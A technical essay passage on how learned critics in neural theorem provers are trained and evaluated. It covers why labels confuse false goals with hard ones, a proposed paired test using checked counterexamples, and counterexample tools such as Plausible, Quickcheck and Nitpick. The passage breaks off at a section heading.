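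In *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, Gauthier (2021) trained a small neural network to estimate whether goals in the proof assistant HOL4 are provable. Human proofs contain no negative examples, so Gauthier took them from the searches of an automated prover, TacticToe. With 30 seconds per theorem, TacticToe proved 8,812 of 15,948 theorems. Gauthier used only these successful searches, labelling the proved goals positive and all others negative. Goals that occurred with both labels counted as positive. Gauthier left out very large goals and kept only the 600 most visited negatives from each search. This left 34,021 positive and 154,388 negative examples.

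Some of those negatives are false goals, and others are provable but too hard for TacticToe in the time it had. Others may be easy goals that the search had barely started on when it found a proof elsewhere, a particular risk because all of these searches succeeded. Favouring the most visited negatives reduces that risk but can't separate false goals from hard ones. The critic still helped guide the search, raising the number of proved theorems to 8,913.

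*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) uses the same kind of negatives as Gauthier's paper. It trains a network to recognise which of the clauses (logical formulas) its prover derives belong to a proof, and treats all the others as negatives. According to a footnote, these are "not necessarily negative", since they may be part of another proof.

Repeating the search improves the labels but does not solve the problem. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers labels from several attempts. In each attempt, the prover continues from a proposed step until its budget runs out, and the label records whether it reached a verified proof. A false goal gets 0 every time. But if the prover can prove a certain hard goal in 1% of its attempts, there is about a 72% chance (0.99³²) that 32 independent attempts all fail, which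 gives the hard goal the same labels as a false one.

These labels contain some information about falsity, because a sound checker never gives a false goal a positive label. The critic will tend to give low scores to goals with features that make them false. It will also tend to give low scores to goals that are long, use unfamiliar definitions or are otherwise hard for the prover, and those features may be easier to learn. If so, the critic will give a short false goal a high score and a long true goal a low one. This, too, is an inference from the labels.

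### An exhausted goal is not a refuted one

HyperTree Proof Search, the method of Lample and colleagues, uses a more refined rule. In each round, the search selects a partial proof, expands its open goals, and assigns values as follows:

```
v(g) = 1                        if g is solved
v(g) = 0                        if g is invalid
v(g) = the critic's score       otherwise
v(g) = v(g₁) × … × v(gₖ)        for a goal g already split into g₁, …, gₖ
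```

Lample and colleagues call a goal invalid if the environment rejected every tactic that the model sampled for it, or if every accepted tactic led to at least one invalid goal. An invalid goal is not necessarily false, because the model samples only 8, 16, 32 or 48 tactics per goal, out of an unlimited number.

A provable goal can therefore count as invalid. Suppose only one tactic makes progress on a goal, and the model proposes it 2% of the time. Eight independent samples all miss it with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, and 48 samples all miss it with probability 38%. If the environment rejects every sampled tactic, the goal gets the value 0 and the search stops visiting it, even though the search hasn't refuted it. The critic then also trains on the goal with a target of 0.

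Newer searches can return to a goal that looked exhausted. In *LEVER* (2026), which searches over partial proofs, the prover can sample tactics again for a goal it has already expanded. AlphaProof, NanoProof and Reaper-1 also sample more tactics at states they visit often. A goal still unproved after six samples may be proved after twelve.

A false goal need not become invalid. In Equations, the rule A + 0 = A works in both directions, so the prover can turn the false goal 2 = 3 into 2 + 0 = 3, then into 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, and so on. The environment accepts each step because each is logically correct. The same is true of many rewriting steps in Lean.

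If the search visits a goal often without solving or exhausting it, Lample and colleagues use the search's average value for the goal's best tactic as the critic's training target. That average comes from the critic's scores for the goals further down. So if the critic gives 0.9 to every variant of a false equation, the target for the equation will also be about 0.9, apart from a depth penalty that some searches apply, and the critic will be trained to repeat its error. Lample and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but nothing in their rule corrects the error until the search exhausts the goal.

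Lample and colleagues also tested giving all unsolved goals a target of 0, as GPT-f does. In Equations, the share of identities solved fell from 78.1% to 63.1%, slightly worse than with no critic. On theorems from Metamath, another proof system, the share solved fell by only one percentage point on the validation set and did not change on the test set. They conclude that setting all these goals to 0 is too pessimistic. Many of the unsolved identities were true but hard, so a target of 0 would have steered the search away from goals that only needed more work.

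### Using refuted goals as negatives

A third option is to label a goal 0 only if a check has shown that it is false, for example by finding a counterexample. A hard goal is then not labeled 0 just because the prover failed to prove it. None of the critics described so far trains on such labels.

| Labels | Critics | Label for a false goal | Label for a hard goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved goals only | Kripner and Straka; Wang and colleagues; Hubert and colleagues | None | None until the prover proves it, then the length of its proof |
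| Unproved goals as negatives | *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*; Gauthier | Negative | Negative until the prover proves it |
| Exhausted goals as negatives, search averages for other unsolved goals | Lample and colleagues | 0 if exhausted, otherwise the search average | The same, until the prover proves it |
| Refuted goals as negatives | None of the above | 0 if a check refutes it, otherwise none | None until the prover proves it |

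The branches that NanoProof discards would be a good source of refuted goals. The most instructive examples would probably be pairs of goals that differ in one detail, such as those left by `exfalso` and `by_contra`, or by `generalize` with and without the equation. The goals in each pair are nearly equal in length and familiarity, so the critic would have to use the hypothesis that distinguishes them to score both correctly.

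This scheme's negatives include only false goals that the check can refute. If the check tries the numbers 0 to 9, the negatives will include many goals that fail at 0 or 1 and none that first fail at 10. The critic may then learn to predict the result of the check instead of whether a goal is false. Labelling every surviving goal as provable would also be a mistake, since some will be false.

### Combining the scores of several goals

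Even a small error about one goal can matter when a tactic leaves several. Suppose there are four, and the critic gives each a score of 0.95. The product rule of Lample and colleagues, which Gauthier also uses, gives the tactic

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If one of the four goals is false, the true value is 0, and better estimates for the other three do not help. If the prover solved the other three, their values would rise to 1 and the product would rise to 0.95, the critic's score for the false goal. If the goal before the tactic had a score of 0.70, the tactic appears to improve the score by 0.11, and a shaping reward based on the difference would add that amount to the prover's reward.

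Because the product rule treats the goals as independent, Gauthier calls the result a lower bound on provability, presumably on the assumption that goals from the same tactic tend to be provable together. The product can be a lower bound only if the individual scores are right, and it is not one when one goal rules out another. For example, `apply_assumption` can use "P implies not Q" to leave the goals P and Q. At least one of these is normally false, but a critic that scores each goal 0.5 gives the pair 0.25.

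AlphaProof, NanoProof and Reaper-1 use the longest predicted branch instead of a product, so a false goal can have no effect on the combined distance. Suppose the critic predicts distances of 8, 5, 4 and 2, and the goal with the 2 is false. The combined distance is 8, and it would change only if the critic predicted more than 8 for the false goal.

The order in which the search works on goals can make this problem worse. AlphaProof favours the goal that looks hardest, with an exploration term that gives the others some visits. This saves effort if the hardest-looking goal is the one that will fail. But it tends to postpone a false goal that the critic scores as easy, so the prover may first use up its compute budget on other goals, whose proofs are useless unless the false goal is proved too. Lample and colleagues see a similar danger in treating proof search as a two-player game, since the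 search may ignore a subgoal "that looks easy but is impossible to solve". In each round, their own method follows all the goals that a tactic leaves. Gauthier's search picks one of the least visited unproved goals each time, so they all get almost the same number of visits.

### What a critic would have to compute

Many false goals contain clues that a critic could use:

```
m : ℕ                 ⊢ Even m               -- small case: fails at m = 1
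x : ℝ, h : x < 0      ⊢ 0 ≤ x ^ 3            -- sign: x ^ 3 is negative
m n : ℕ               ⊢ 2 * m = 2 * n + 1    -- parity: left even, right odd
n : ℕ                 ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n        -- missing hypothesis: 2 ≤ n
```

A neural network could plausibly learn to recognise all of these, but training only on proved goals does little to teach a critic to do so. In its data, an equation has an even number on one side and an odd number on the other only when the hypotheses are contradictory, so checking parity would hardly improve its predictions. The underlying language model may have learned about parity from mathematical texts, but the critic's training does not reward using that knowledge to detect false goals.

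Better labels might not be enough, because some false goals take several steps of calculation to refute:

```
n : ℕ, h : n < 10     ⊢ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 11)      -- provable
-- clear h
n : ℕ                 ⊢ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 11)      -- false at n = 10
```

The formula gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 9, but at n = 10 it gives 121, which is 11 × 11. A language model that reasons in writing can try the values in order and will reach the counterexample on the eleventh try. It might also notice that n = 11 makes all three terms divisible by 11. Either way, it can write down each result and use it in the next step.

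Most of the critics described here score a goal in a single forward pass, in which the network processes the goal once and returns a number without writing any intermediate steps. NanoProof's critic has to fit any calculation into its network's 26 layers. It would have to choose a value, compute the formula, test whether the result is prime, and try other values if it is. A single pass will not always fail, because a large network may be able to test several values in parallel or may have learned this formula from a textbook. But the amount of calculation is fixed in advance, whereas a reasoning model can continue for longer on a goal that needs it. This argument is based on how the models work and does not show how often either kind succeeds.

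Speed is the main advantage of a single pass. Gauthier's network scores a goal in 1 to 10 milliseconds. In Lample and colleagues' Lean evaluation, a search may expand 5,000 goals. A reasoning model that spent 30 seconds on each goal in turn would take about 42 hours for the scoring alone.

Provers can reduce this extra work by reasoning about fewer goals. CoCo-Prover, for example, reasons about whether a goal is false only after a failed attempt to prove it. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a different compromise for a Lean prover that needs no training of its own and uses a prompted model as its critic. The critic scores a batch of new states in one call, and the search drops those it rates as infeasible. Dropping a state is a stronger measure than giving it a low score, because a prover can return to a goal with a low score. If the critic wrongly rates a hard goal as infeasible, the search loses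 that goal unless another attempt happens to produce it again.

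## Testing whether a critic can tell false goals from hard ones

A critic can help a proof search without recognising false goals. If most of the goals a prover fails on are hard rather than false, a critic that has learned to recognise easy goals will direct most of the effort well. The number of theorems proved with its help is therefore a poor measure of how it treats false goals. A direct test needs pairs of nearly identical goals, one known to be provable and the other known to be false.

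### Building the pairs

1. Collect goals from finished proofs of theorems that are not in the critic's training data. Leave out whole theorems rather than single goals, because goals from the same proof resemble one another.
2. Make a false partner for each goal with one small edit, such as dropping a hypothesis or applying `left`, `congr` or `exfalso`.
3. Keep the partner only if it has a counterexample and Lean confirms that the values satisfy every hypothesis and violate the target.
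4. Add hard goals that a person or a stronger prover has proved and on which the prover at hand fails in several full-length attempts. Make false partners for these too.
5. Have the critic score every goal separately, with no sign of which goals belong together.

The check in step 3 is necessary because the same kind of edit can leave a goal provable:

```
n : ℕ, h₁ : 0 < n, h₂ : 2 ≤ n    ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n     -- provable
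-- clear h₂
n : ℕ, h₁ : 0 < n                ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n     -- false at n = 1
-- clear h₁  (in place of clear h₂)
n : ℕ, h₂ : 2 ≤ n                ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n     -- still provable
```

Dropping h₁ leaves the goal provable because h₂ already implies it. Some benchmarks allow a few such exceptions. *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests how faithfully models translate written reasoning into formal statements, changes valid reasoning steps into ones that are usually invalid. That is good enough for estimating an average error rate, but in a paired test, every partner that is still provable can make a correct score look like a mistake.

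The simplest design compares a goal with a version that has lost a hypothesis and is therefore shorter. A critic could get every such pair right by always preferring the longer goal, or every pair wrong by always preferring the shorter one, without assessing whether either goal is true. Comparing the second and third goals in the example removes this clue, since both have lost one hypothesis.

Partners should also be plausible. For *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark in ordinary mathematical language, an expert reviewed false theorems made from true problems, reworded them to look as plausible as possible, and discarded any that were meaningless or too easy to detect, leaving 504 problems. Unsafe tactics from a prover's own searches need less of this work, because they produce the false goals that the critic will have to score.

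### Making false statements in bulk

Expert review is too slow for a test with thousands of pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, automated the edit and the check. Their aim was to train language models to find counterexamples and prove them correct in Lean, and existing data contained few false statements to practise on. They therefore wrote a Lean tactic that removes a hypothesis from a known theorem:

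```
original theorem      ∀ x, H₁ x → H₂ x → C x
without H₁            ∀ x, H₂ x → C x          -- may be false
statement to prove    ∃ x, H₂ x ∧ ¬ C x        -- a proof refutes the line above
```

The paper came out in March 2026 and was revised in October. The current version corrects the statement to prove, which now has the form shown here, and warns that removing a hypothesis does not guarantee a false statement. The 575,000 problems that the tactic produced are therefore only candidates for false statements.

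One of their examples starts from a goal inside a proof, which is exactly the kind of material a critic scores. It concerns a sequence of integers from a 2001 competition problem, in which each term from the fifth onward depends on the four before it:

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ − xₙ₋₂ + xₙ₋₃ − xₙ₋₄

The hypotheses are x₁₀ = −267, x₁₁ = 211, x₁₂ = 375 and x₁₃ ≠ 420, and the target is x₁₄ ≠ 523. The goal is provable because x₁₄ equals x₁₃ + 103. Without the hypothesis about x₁₃ the goal is false, since the sequence with x₁₃ = 420 has x₁₄ = 523.

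This example also shows that the negation is easy to get wrong. A case study in the paper's appendix prints the condition for a counterexample as x₁₄ ≠ 523, when it should be x₁₄ = 523. It then treats a sequence with x₁₄ = 0 as a correct answer, but that sequence satisfies the target rather than violating it. Lean would accept a proof of the misprinted statement, so anyone building a test set has to check both that the proof is valid and that it refutes the right statement.

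Li and colleagues trained two models together. Qwen3 8B, a general language model, proposes a counterexample in words, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, a model specialised in Lean, writes the formal proof. In each of 56 rounds, the models attempted about 10,000 candidates, Lean checked the proofs, and both models trained on the results, weighted by reward. A reward for complete refutations alone would be rare. The models therefore also earned a smaller reward for proving a second theorem that the tactic generated from the same dropped hypothesis. (Any counterexample to the weakened statement must violate the dropped hypothesis, since otherwise it would refute the original theorem as well.)

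On 3,000 candidates held back for validation, the trained pair refuted 49.8% at the first attempt and 54.1% within nine attempts. When trained with only the main reward, it refuted about 43% and 47%. The best existing prover reached 25.4% and 39.9%. Most of the gain came from training the model that writes proofs, which by itself raised first-attempt success from 26.2% to 47.2%. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised it to 30.9%.

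Li and colleagues then compared the trained pair with existing models on three more sets. For-Counter contains formalised problems from textbooks of counterexamples. Veri-Reason contains reasoning steps that another prover produced, and Veri-Formalize contains faulty formalisations of correct theorems. The table gives the number of statements refuted in one attempt and in nine.

| Test set | Size | Li and colleagues | Best existing model |
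|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 1,058 | 222 / 302 | 127 / 224 |
| Veri-Reason | 3,000 | 213 / 295 | 144 / 234 |
| Veri-Formalize | 3,000 | 174 / 313 | 111 / 249 |

The results are counts instead of percentages because the sets contain inaccuracies, so nobody knows how many of the statements a perfect system could refute. The comparison models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The trained models also made basic mistakes. In one attempt at the sequence problem, Qwen3 proposed a sequence of complex numbers, although the problem requires integers. In another, the proof model replaced the sequence it was given with one that violates the recurrence.

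The models look for refutations and do not score goals, so none of this tests a critic, but the method supplies most of what a test needs. If the models can refute 54% of all 575,000 candidates, as they did on the validation set, there would be about 310,000 false statements, each paired with a provable original. The remaining candidates include both true statements and false ones that the models failed to refute, so a tester should discard them. Discarding them makes the test somewhat too easy, because the subtlest false statements are the most likely to be missing.

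### What to measure

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the critic gives the provable goal the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the critic predicts distances, the shorter distance counts as the higher score. A critic that guesses will average 50%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for 50 pairs and 2.5 points for 400.

The overall ranking accuracy, or area under the ROC curve, ignores the pairing. It is the chance that a random goal of one kind scores above a random goal of another kind, again counting ties as half. It is worth calculating separately for easy against hard goals and for provable against false ones, because a good result on the first comparison can hide a bad result on the second.

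Suppose that a critic gives 0.8 to goals that look short and familiar and 0.2 to all others, and that the edits which make goals false do not change how they look:

| Goals | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy goals | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard goals | 20 | 80 |
| 100 false partners of the easy goals | 90 | 10 |
| 100 false partners of the hard goals | 20 | 80 |

An easy goal outscores a hard one with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and they tie with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. With ties counted as half, the ranking accuracy for easy against hard goals is a good 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. But the ranking accuracy for provable against false goals is only 0.50, because 110 of the 200 goals in each group score 0.8. The paired accuracy is also 50%, since every pair is a tie.

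A test on ordinary search records would miss the problem. Suppose that nine in ten of the unproved goals in the records are hard and one in ten is a false partner of an easy goal. If the critic's accuracy at ranking proved goals above unproved ones is 0.85 for the hard goals and 0.50 for the false ones, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.82.

If the search discards goals that score below some threshold, the tester should also report what share of the false goals scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a search using the critic in the example keeps 55% of all false goals and 90% of those made from easy goals, while discarding 80% of the hard but provable ones. False goals can pass the threshold even when the critic ranks every provable goal above every false one. For example, if a critic scored every provable goal 0.9 and every false goal 0.7, a search with a threshold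 of 0.6 would keep all the false goals. If the search has no threshold and expands the best goal first, the equivalent figure is how often a false goal outscores the provable goals in the same queue.

A critic that estimates its own prover's chance of success, like the one from Lample and colleagues, is right to score hard and false goals equally low. But a false partner of an easy goal should score well below the original however the score is defined, so these pairs are the fairest part of the test. In the example, such partners also outrank the hard goals 85% of the time, so the search would work on them first.

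### A prompted critic that predicts success

*VERITAS* uses a prompted model as its critic. Its results show how well the critic can predict success, but not whether it detects false goals. The experiments used two general language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean.

The prover first samples five complete proofs of each theorem. If they all fail, the critic reads the theorem and the failed proofs, with Lean's verdict on each, and estimates the probability that further search will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.1, the theorem gets two rounds of search instead of ten. The table shows how many theorems the prover then solved.

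| Critic's estimate | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

Calculated from these four bands, the accuracy of ranking solved theorems above unsolved ones is about 0.86 for both models. Part of that accuracy could arise because the theorems the critic rated lowest got less search. But the other provers in the comparison used their full budgets on those theorems and solved at most two of them, so the low ratings mostly predicted failure correctly.

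They are not evidence of falsity. The critic also judges separately whether the theorem is false as stated, and it marked 9 theorems as false with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 12 with GPT-6 Luna. The prover solved one of them, so at least that mark was wrong. The other 20 marks may be right, since several miniF2F statements are known to be false in their Lean versions, but confirming each one would take a counterexample, not just a failure to prove the theorem.

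The critic also scores partial proofs during a search. It is instructed to give 0 if the remaining goal is false or would need contradictory hypotheses, and a low score if the goal is no simpler than the original theorem. The search drops anything that scores below 0.05, so a dropped goal may be false or just hard.

Without the critic, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved one more theorem and GPT-6 Luna proved five more, but the search cost 41% and 26% more, respectively. These gains may be partly chance, since the 95% intervals run from four fewer theorems to six more for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from zero to ten more for GPT-6 Luna. The critic is a good way to save money, but it probably makes the search miss a few provable theorems that looked hopeless.

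### Why unsolved goals cannot stand in for false ones

Provers fail on many true statements, so the test's false goals need counterexamples, even though it would be much easier to use goals that a prover has failed on. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a set of 4,028 lemmas that language models wrote for Lean's mathematical library. The best single model proved about 19% of them, and all the models together proved 37%. At least a fifth of the lemmas that the best model failed on were therefore provable. An audit of a sample of the lemmas that no model proved found that 78% were mathematically sound, so labelling every unproved lemma false would have been wrong for most of them.

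The same prover can also fail in one run and succeed in another. The main *VERITAS* runs left 32 theorems unsolved with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 42 with GPT-6 Luna. Across all the runs in the paper, including those of rival methods, only 25 and 28 remained unsolved. So 7 of the Haiku failures and 14 of the Luna failures were on provable theorems.

Some benchmark statements are provably false. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. They mechanically certified 398 of their 4,833 findings, including counterexamples and theorems that hold only because their hypotheses are contradictory. A tester should look for both kinds before using benchmark theorems as hard goals. If a false statement were included among the hard goals, the test would penalise a critic for scoring it correctly.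 A theorem with contradictory hypotheses may have a short proof unrelated to its apparent difficulty.

### Tests of trained critics

No published experiment appears to have tested a trained critic on goals with checked counterexamples. Such a test would take little compute, since Gauthier's network needs at most 10 milliseconds per goal and could score 1,000 pairs in about 20 seconds.

The nearest existing test uses whole proofs. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) assembled 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. They made the incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each, including changing a single detail, such as swapping two similar hypotheses, and adding comments that justify the faulty reasoning. They prompted existing language models to judge the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, scoring the correct proof higher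 in 70.1% of pairs. When it saw both proofs together and had to be right in both orders, it chose correctly in 59.8% of pairs.

Models that specialise in writing Lean proofs did much worse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 13.7% when it scored the proofs separately. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models learn to produce correct proofs but not to detect errors. This benchmark counts ties as failures, so the low score does not mean that the model prefers wrong proofs. A model that gave every proof the same score would get 0%, and one of the models did get 0%. A test of critics should report ties separately, because a critic that cannot tell two goals apart needs a different remedy from one that prefers the false goal.

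*FormalRewardBench* also leaves open whether a critic can tell false goals from hard ones. Its theorems are true, and apart from the 50 pairs in which Python code replaces the proof, Lean rejects its incorrect proofs. A false goal after an accepted tactic is harder to notice because the steps so far contain no error.

A master's thesis from Vilnius, *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks* (Sadi, 2026), comes closer to a trained critic. Sadi reports that 75–83% of the syntactically valid tactics from three Lean provers are "logically incorrect", meaning that they parse but fail to advance the proof state, for example because they do not fit the types in the goal. This figure does not measure how often a tactic turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. The step from 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 + x = 5 would count as correct, because Lean accepts it and the goal changes.

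The thesis is more relevant for its value head, a small network that estimates whether a goal state is solvable. Sadi trained it on 100,000 states, half from finished proofs and half from failed attempts, so its negatives are unsolved goals rather than false ones. An earlier version, trained with artificially corrupted states as negatives, scored nearly every state in the search close to 1. This is a reason to test with false goals from real searches as well as edited ones.

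The final network sees only seven yes-or-no features of a state, such as whether it contains an equation, an "or" or more than one goal, so it can give at most 128 different scores. "n(n + 1) is even" and its false generalization "m is even" have the same seven features, so the network must give them the same score. The same is true of the three versions of n + 2 ≤ 2n above. Yet the prover that used the network to discard states scoring below 0.60 solved 51.9% of 1,000 theorems, compared with 45.7% for the previous prover. Some of that gain may come from other changes, since the new prover also sampled more varied tactics and had 240 seconds per theorem instead of 180.

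## Searching for counterexamples to goal states

A single counterexample proves that a goal is false, while a critic only estimates whether the goal is provable. Tools that search for counterexamples are older than learned provers. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced QuickCheck in 2000 to test Haskell programs on random inputs. Developers of proof assistants later built similar tools so that people could discover that a lemma is false before trying to prove it. A prover can run the same tools on every new goal.

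A goal is **refuted** if the check finds a counterexample and **untested** if the check cannot run. If the check runs and finds no counterexample, the goal is **surviving**, though it may still be false.

### Testing with random values

Plausible is a version of QuickCheck for Lean. To see how it works, take the false goal that `left` produces from "x = 2 or x = −2". Plausible first moves the variables and hypotheses back into the statement, which becomes "for every integer x, if x² = 4 then x = 2". It then draws values for x, roughly from small to large, and evaluates the hypothesis and the target for each. A run might look like this:

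```
x : ℤ, h : x ^ 2 = 4    ⊢ x = 2

x =  0    hypothesis 0 = 4 fails                            sample rejected
x =  3    hypothesis 9 = 4 fails                            sample rejected
x =  2    hypothesis 4 = 4 holds, target  2 = 2 holds       test passed
x = -2    hypothesis 4 = 4 holds, target -2 = 2 fails       counterexample
```

An "if" statement with a false hypothesis is true, so Plausible could have counted 0 and 3 as passed tests. It rejects them because they provide no evidence about the target. By default, it reports success only after 100 samples have satisfied the hypotheses and passed.

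When a test fails, Plausible tries to shrink the counterexample. It can't shrink the one here, because −1, 0 and 1 all violate the hypothesis. For the false goal "m is even", the first counterexample might be 37. If the shrinking procedure tries repeated halves, rounded down, it skips 18, which is even, and accepts 9. From 9 it skips 4 and 2 and accepts 1, where it stops because 0 is even. Both 37 and 1 disprove the goal, but smaller values are easier to read and take less computation to recheck.

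Random testing can also distinguish, at least partly, the goals that `exfalso` leaves from those that `by_contra` leaves. If `exfalso` leaves the hypothesis 0 < n and the target False, any positive n is a counterexample. After `by_contra`, no n satisfies all the hypotheses, so Plausible rejects every sample and gives up. The check has to leave this goal untested even though it is provable, because the rejected samples don't show whether the hypotheses are contradictory or just hard to satisfy.

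Isabelle's counterexample tool, Quickcheck, can test a goal on random values or on all values up to a size limit. In the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, the exhaustive search always refutes the goal x = 2 at the fifth value. A third method, symbolic testing, leaves parts of a value open until the evaluation needs them. If a hypothesis requires a sorted list and the first two elements are out of order, one test rules out every list that begins with them.

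The examples that come with Isabelle include the claim that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the original order. Random and exhaustive testing both refute it. The lists [0] and [1] are a counterexample, since one side gives [1, 0] and the other [0, 1]. Neither method finds a counterexample to the true statement that reversing a list twice restores it. Quickcheck's source code, *Tools/quickcheck.ML* by Berghofer, Haftmann and Bulwahn, has settings for the size of the values, the number of iterations and the running time, so a prover can adjust the effort spent on each goal.

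### Searching for a small finite model

Nitpick, another tool for Isabelle, searches for counterexamples using a SAT solver instead of evaluating the goal on one set of values after another. Blanchette and Nipkow explain in *Nitpick* that it replaces infinite types with finite subsets and passes the resulting problem to Kodkod, a program that relies on the solver. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment that makes it true.

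In simplified form, Nitpick would treat the goal x = 2 as follows:

1. Limit the integers to a finite range, say −4 to 4.
2. Introduce nine true-or-false variables, one for each value x could have, and require exactly one of them to be true.
3. Add the hypothesis x² = 4, which leaves only 2 and −2.
4. Add the negation of the target, which excludes 2.
5. Ask the solver for a solution and translate it back, which gives x = −2.

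If the solver finds no solution, Nitpick can try again with larger ranges. A range from −3 to 3 would be too small for Nitpick to confirm the hypothesis here, because it contains x = −2 but not the number 4.

The solver treats hypotheses as constraints, so it doesn't have to guess values that satisfy them. This helps with goals about functions. In the earlier example, `specialize` left the hypothesis f(2) = 0 and the target f(3) = 0. If all numbers are from 0 to 3, f is one of 256 possible four-entry tables. To find a counterexample, the solver only has to set f(2) to 0 and f(3) to something else.

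A very small range of values is often enough to find a counterexample. *Theory Manual_Nits*, a file that accompanies Nitpick's manual, includes the claim that n − 2 is odd whenever n is odd. Nitpick refutes it using only four natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so for n = 1 the result is 0, which is even. But a finite range can also exclude a counterexample. The claim that n² + n + 11 is always prime first fails at n = 10, where the value is 121. To confirm this, a model finder, unlike an exhaustive tester, needs a range that includes 121 as well as 10.

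### Goals that the tools cannot evaluate

A random tester must be able to compute whether each hypothesis and the target hold. If a hypothesis states that f(n) = 0 for every natural number n, no finite number of evaluations can confirm it. Plausible also requires instructions for generating, shrinking and printing values of user-defined data types. Goals in software verification often contain many such types.

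Goals about real numbers are often hard to test by computation. The middle term x² left the goal 2xy ≤ x² for real x and y, which is false at x = y = 1. A person can see this easily, but Lean constructs real numbers from infinite sequences of rational numbers, and no program can decide for two arbitrary real numbers whether one is at most the other. A prover can instead test the goal with rational numbers. The values x = y = 1 refute both the rational version and the original, since addition, multiplication and ≤ work the same way on both types.

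Replacing real numbers with rationals isn't always safe. For every real x ≥ 0, some real y satisfies y² = x, but no rational y does when x = 2. A prover should therefore check any counterexample again in the original goal. A rational test can also miss a counterexample. If the hypothesis is x² = 2 and the target is 0 < x, the only counterexample is −√2, which the test will never find because no rational number satisfies the hypothesis.

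Nitpick accepts goals about rational and real numbers, according to its user guide, *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), but its answers are not always right. On an Isabelle mailing list, van Rijnswou reported that Isabelle accepted a proof that a times 1/b equals a/b for integers a and b with b ≠ 0, yet Nitpick reported counterexamples to the same lemma. It sometimes gave a = 0 and b = 3, and sometimes a = 2 and b = 2, although both sides equal 1 in the second case.

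### How certain a counterexample is

Nitpick labels a counterexample "genuine" if its values refute the goal. A "quasi genuine" counterexample is genuine unless it contradicts an axiom that Nitpick left out. A "potentially spurious" one may result from Nitpick's finite approximation. The manual in Isabelle (2011) describes an option that passes potentially spurious counterexamples to Isabelle's `auto` tactic to check whether they are genuine.

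*Theory Manual_Nits* has an example with infinite lists. Suppose xs is the list that starts with a and continues with xs itself, and ys satisfies the same equation. Both lists then repeat a forever, so they are equal. If the setting that checks the equality of infinite lists is turned off, Nitpick returns a quasi genuine counterexample to this true statement. With the setting on, as it is by default, Nitpick finds none for sizes 1 to 5. A prover that treated every reported counterexample as genuine would discard provable goals of this kind.

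According to its documentation, a Plausible test can return a failure only with a proof that the statement is false, which avoids spurious counterexamples. The test can also return success, or "gave up" if it could not generate values that satisfy the hypotheses.

| Outcome of the check | Plausible | Quickcheck | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | failure | genuine | genuine |
| Surviving | success | none | none |
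| Untested | gave up, or no way to evaluate the goal | unknown | quasi genuine or potentially spurious, until another check confirms the values |

A prover that calls Plausible as an ordinary tactic can easily misinterpret its results. Plausible raises an error both when it finds a counterexample and when it gives up, so counting every error as a refutation would label some provable goals false. When all the tests pass, it closes the goal without proving it, as Lean's `admit` does. If the prover recorded such a goal as proved, a critic could learn from a false goal with a positive label.

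Ma (2025) described the first problem in *How to use `plausible`*, a thread in the Lean Zulip chat. Ma's goal was the true statement that if x and y have no common factor, then neither do x² and y. About 60.8% of random pairs satisfy the hypothesis, and Plausible had generated several, according to the log, but it still reported that it gave up "1 times". This is probably because it starts with the smallest values. If x and y are both 0, their greatest common divisor is 0 instead of 1, so retrying at that size cannot help.

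### Hypotheses that few samples satisfy

Some hypotheses are so restrictive that random values almost never satisfy them. Suppose a goal about binary search assumes that a list is sorted, and its only counterexamples are lists of ten different numbers. Ten different numbers have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one is sorted. Finding 100 sorted lists by randomly generating lists of ten different numbers would take about 363 million samples on average.

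A tester that draws lists of all lengths would not give up, however. Lists with zero or one element are always sorted, and one in six lists of three different numbers is. The tester would soon collect 100 sorted lists, nearly all of them short, and report success even though it had hardly tested the cases in which the goal is false.

The remedy is to generate only values that satisfy the hypothesis. For pairs with x ≤ y, Plausible's documentation suggests drawing x and a difference d, and setting y = x + d. The same method can build a sorted list from a first element and a series of differences. Specimen, a Lean library, can derive such generators automatically from a relation's definition.

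### Placeholders

Goals with unfilled placeholders, such as 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, need separate treatment. A tester that treated ?m as an ordinary variable would try 0 in the first goal or 6 in the second and report a counterexample, although the pair is provable. Refuting such a pair requires showing that every possible value of ?m fails at least one of the goals, which sampling cannot do.

The simplest policy is to count goals with an unfilled placeholder as untested until a tactic fills it, and to test the other goals in the state as usual. Once the placeholder has a value, the counterexample search has to run on every goal that contained it.

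### A generator built for databases

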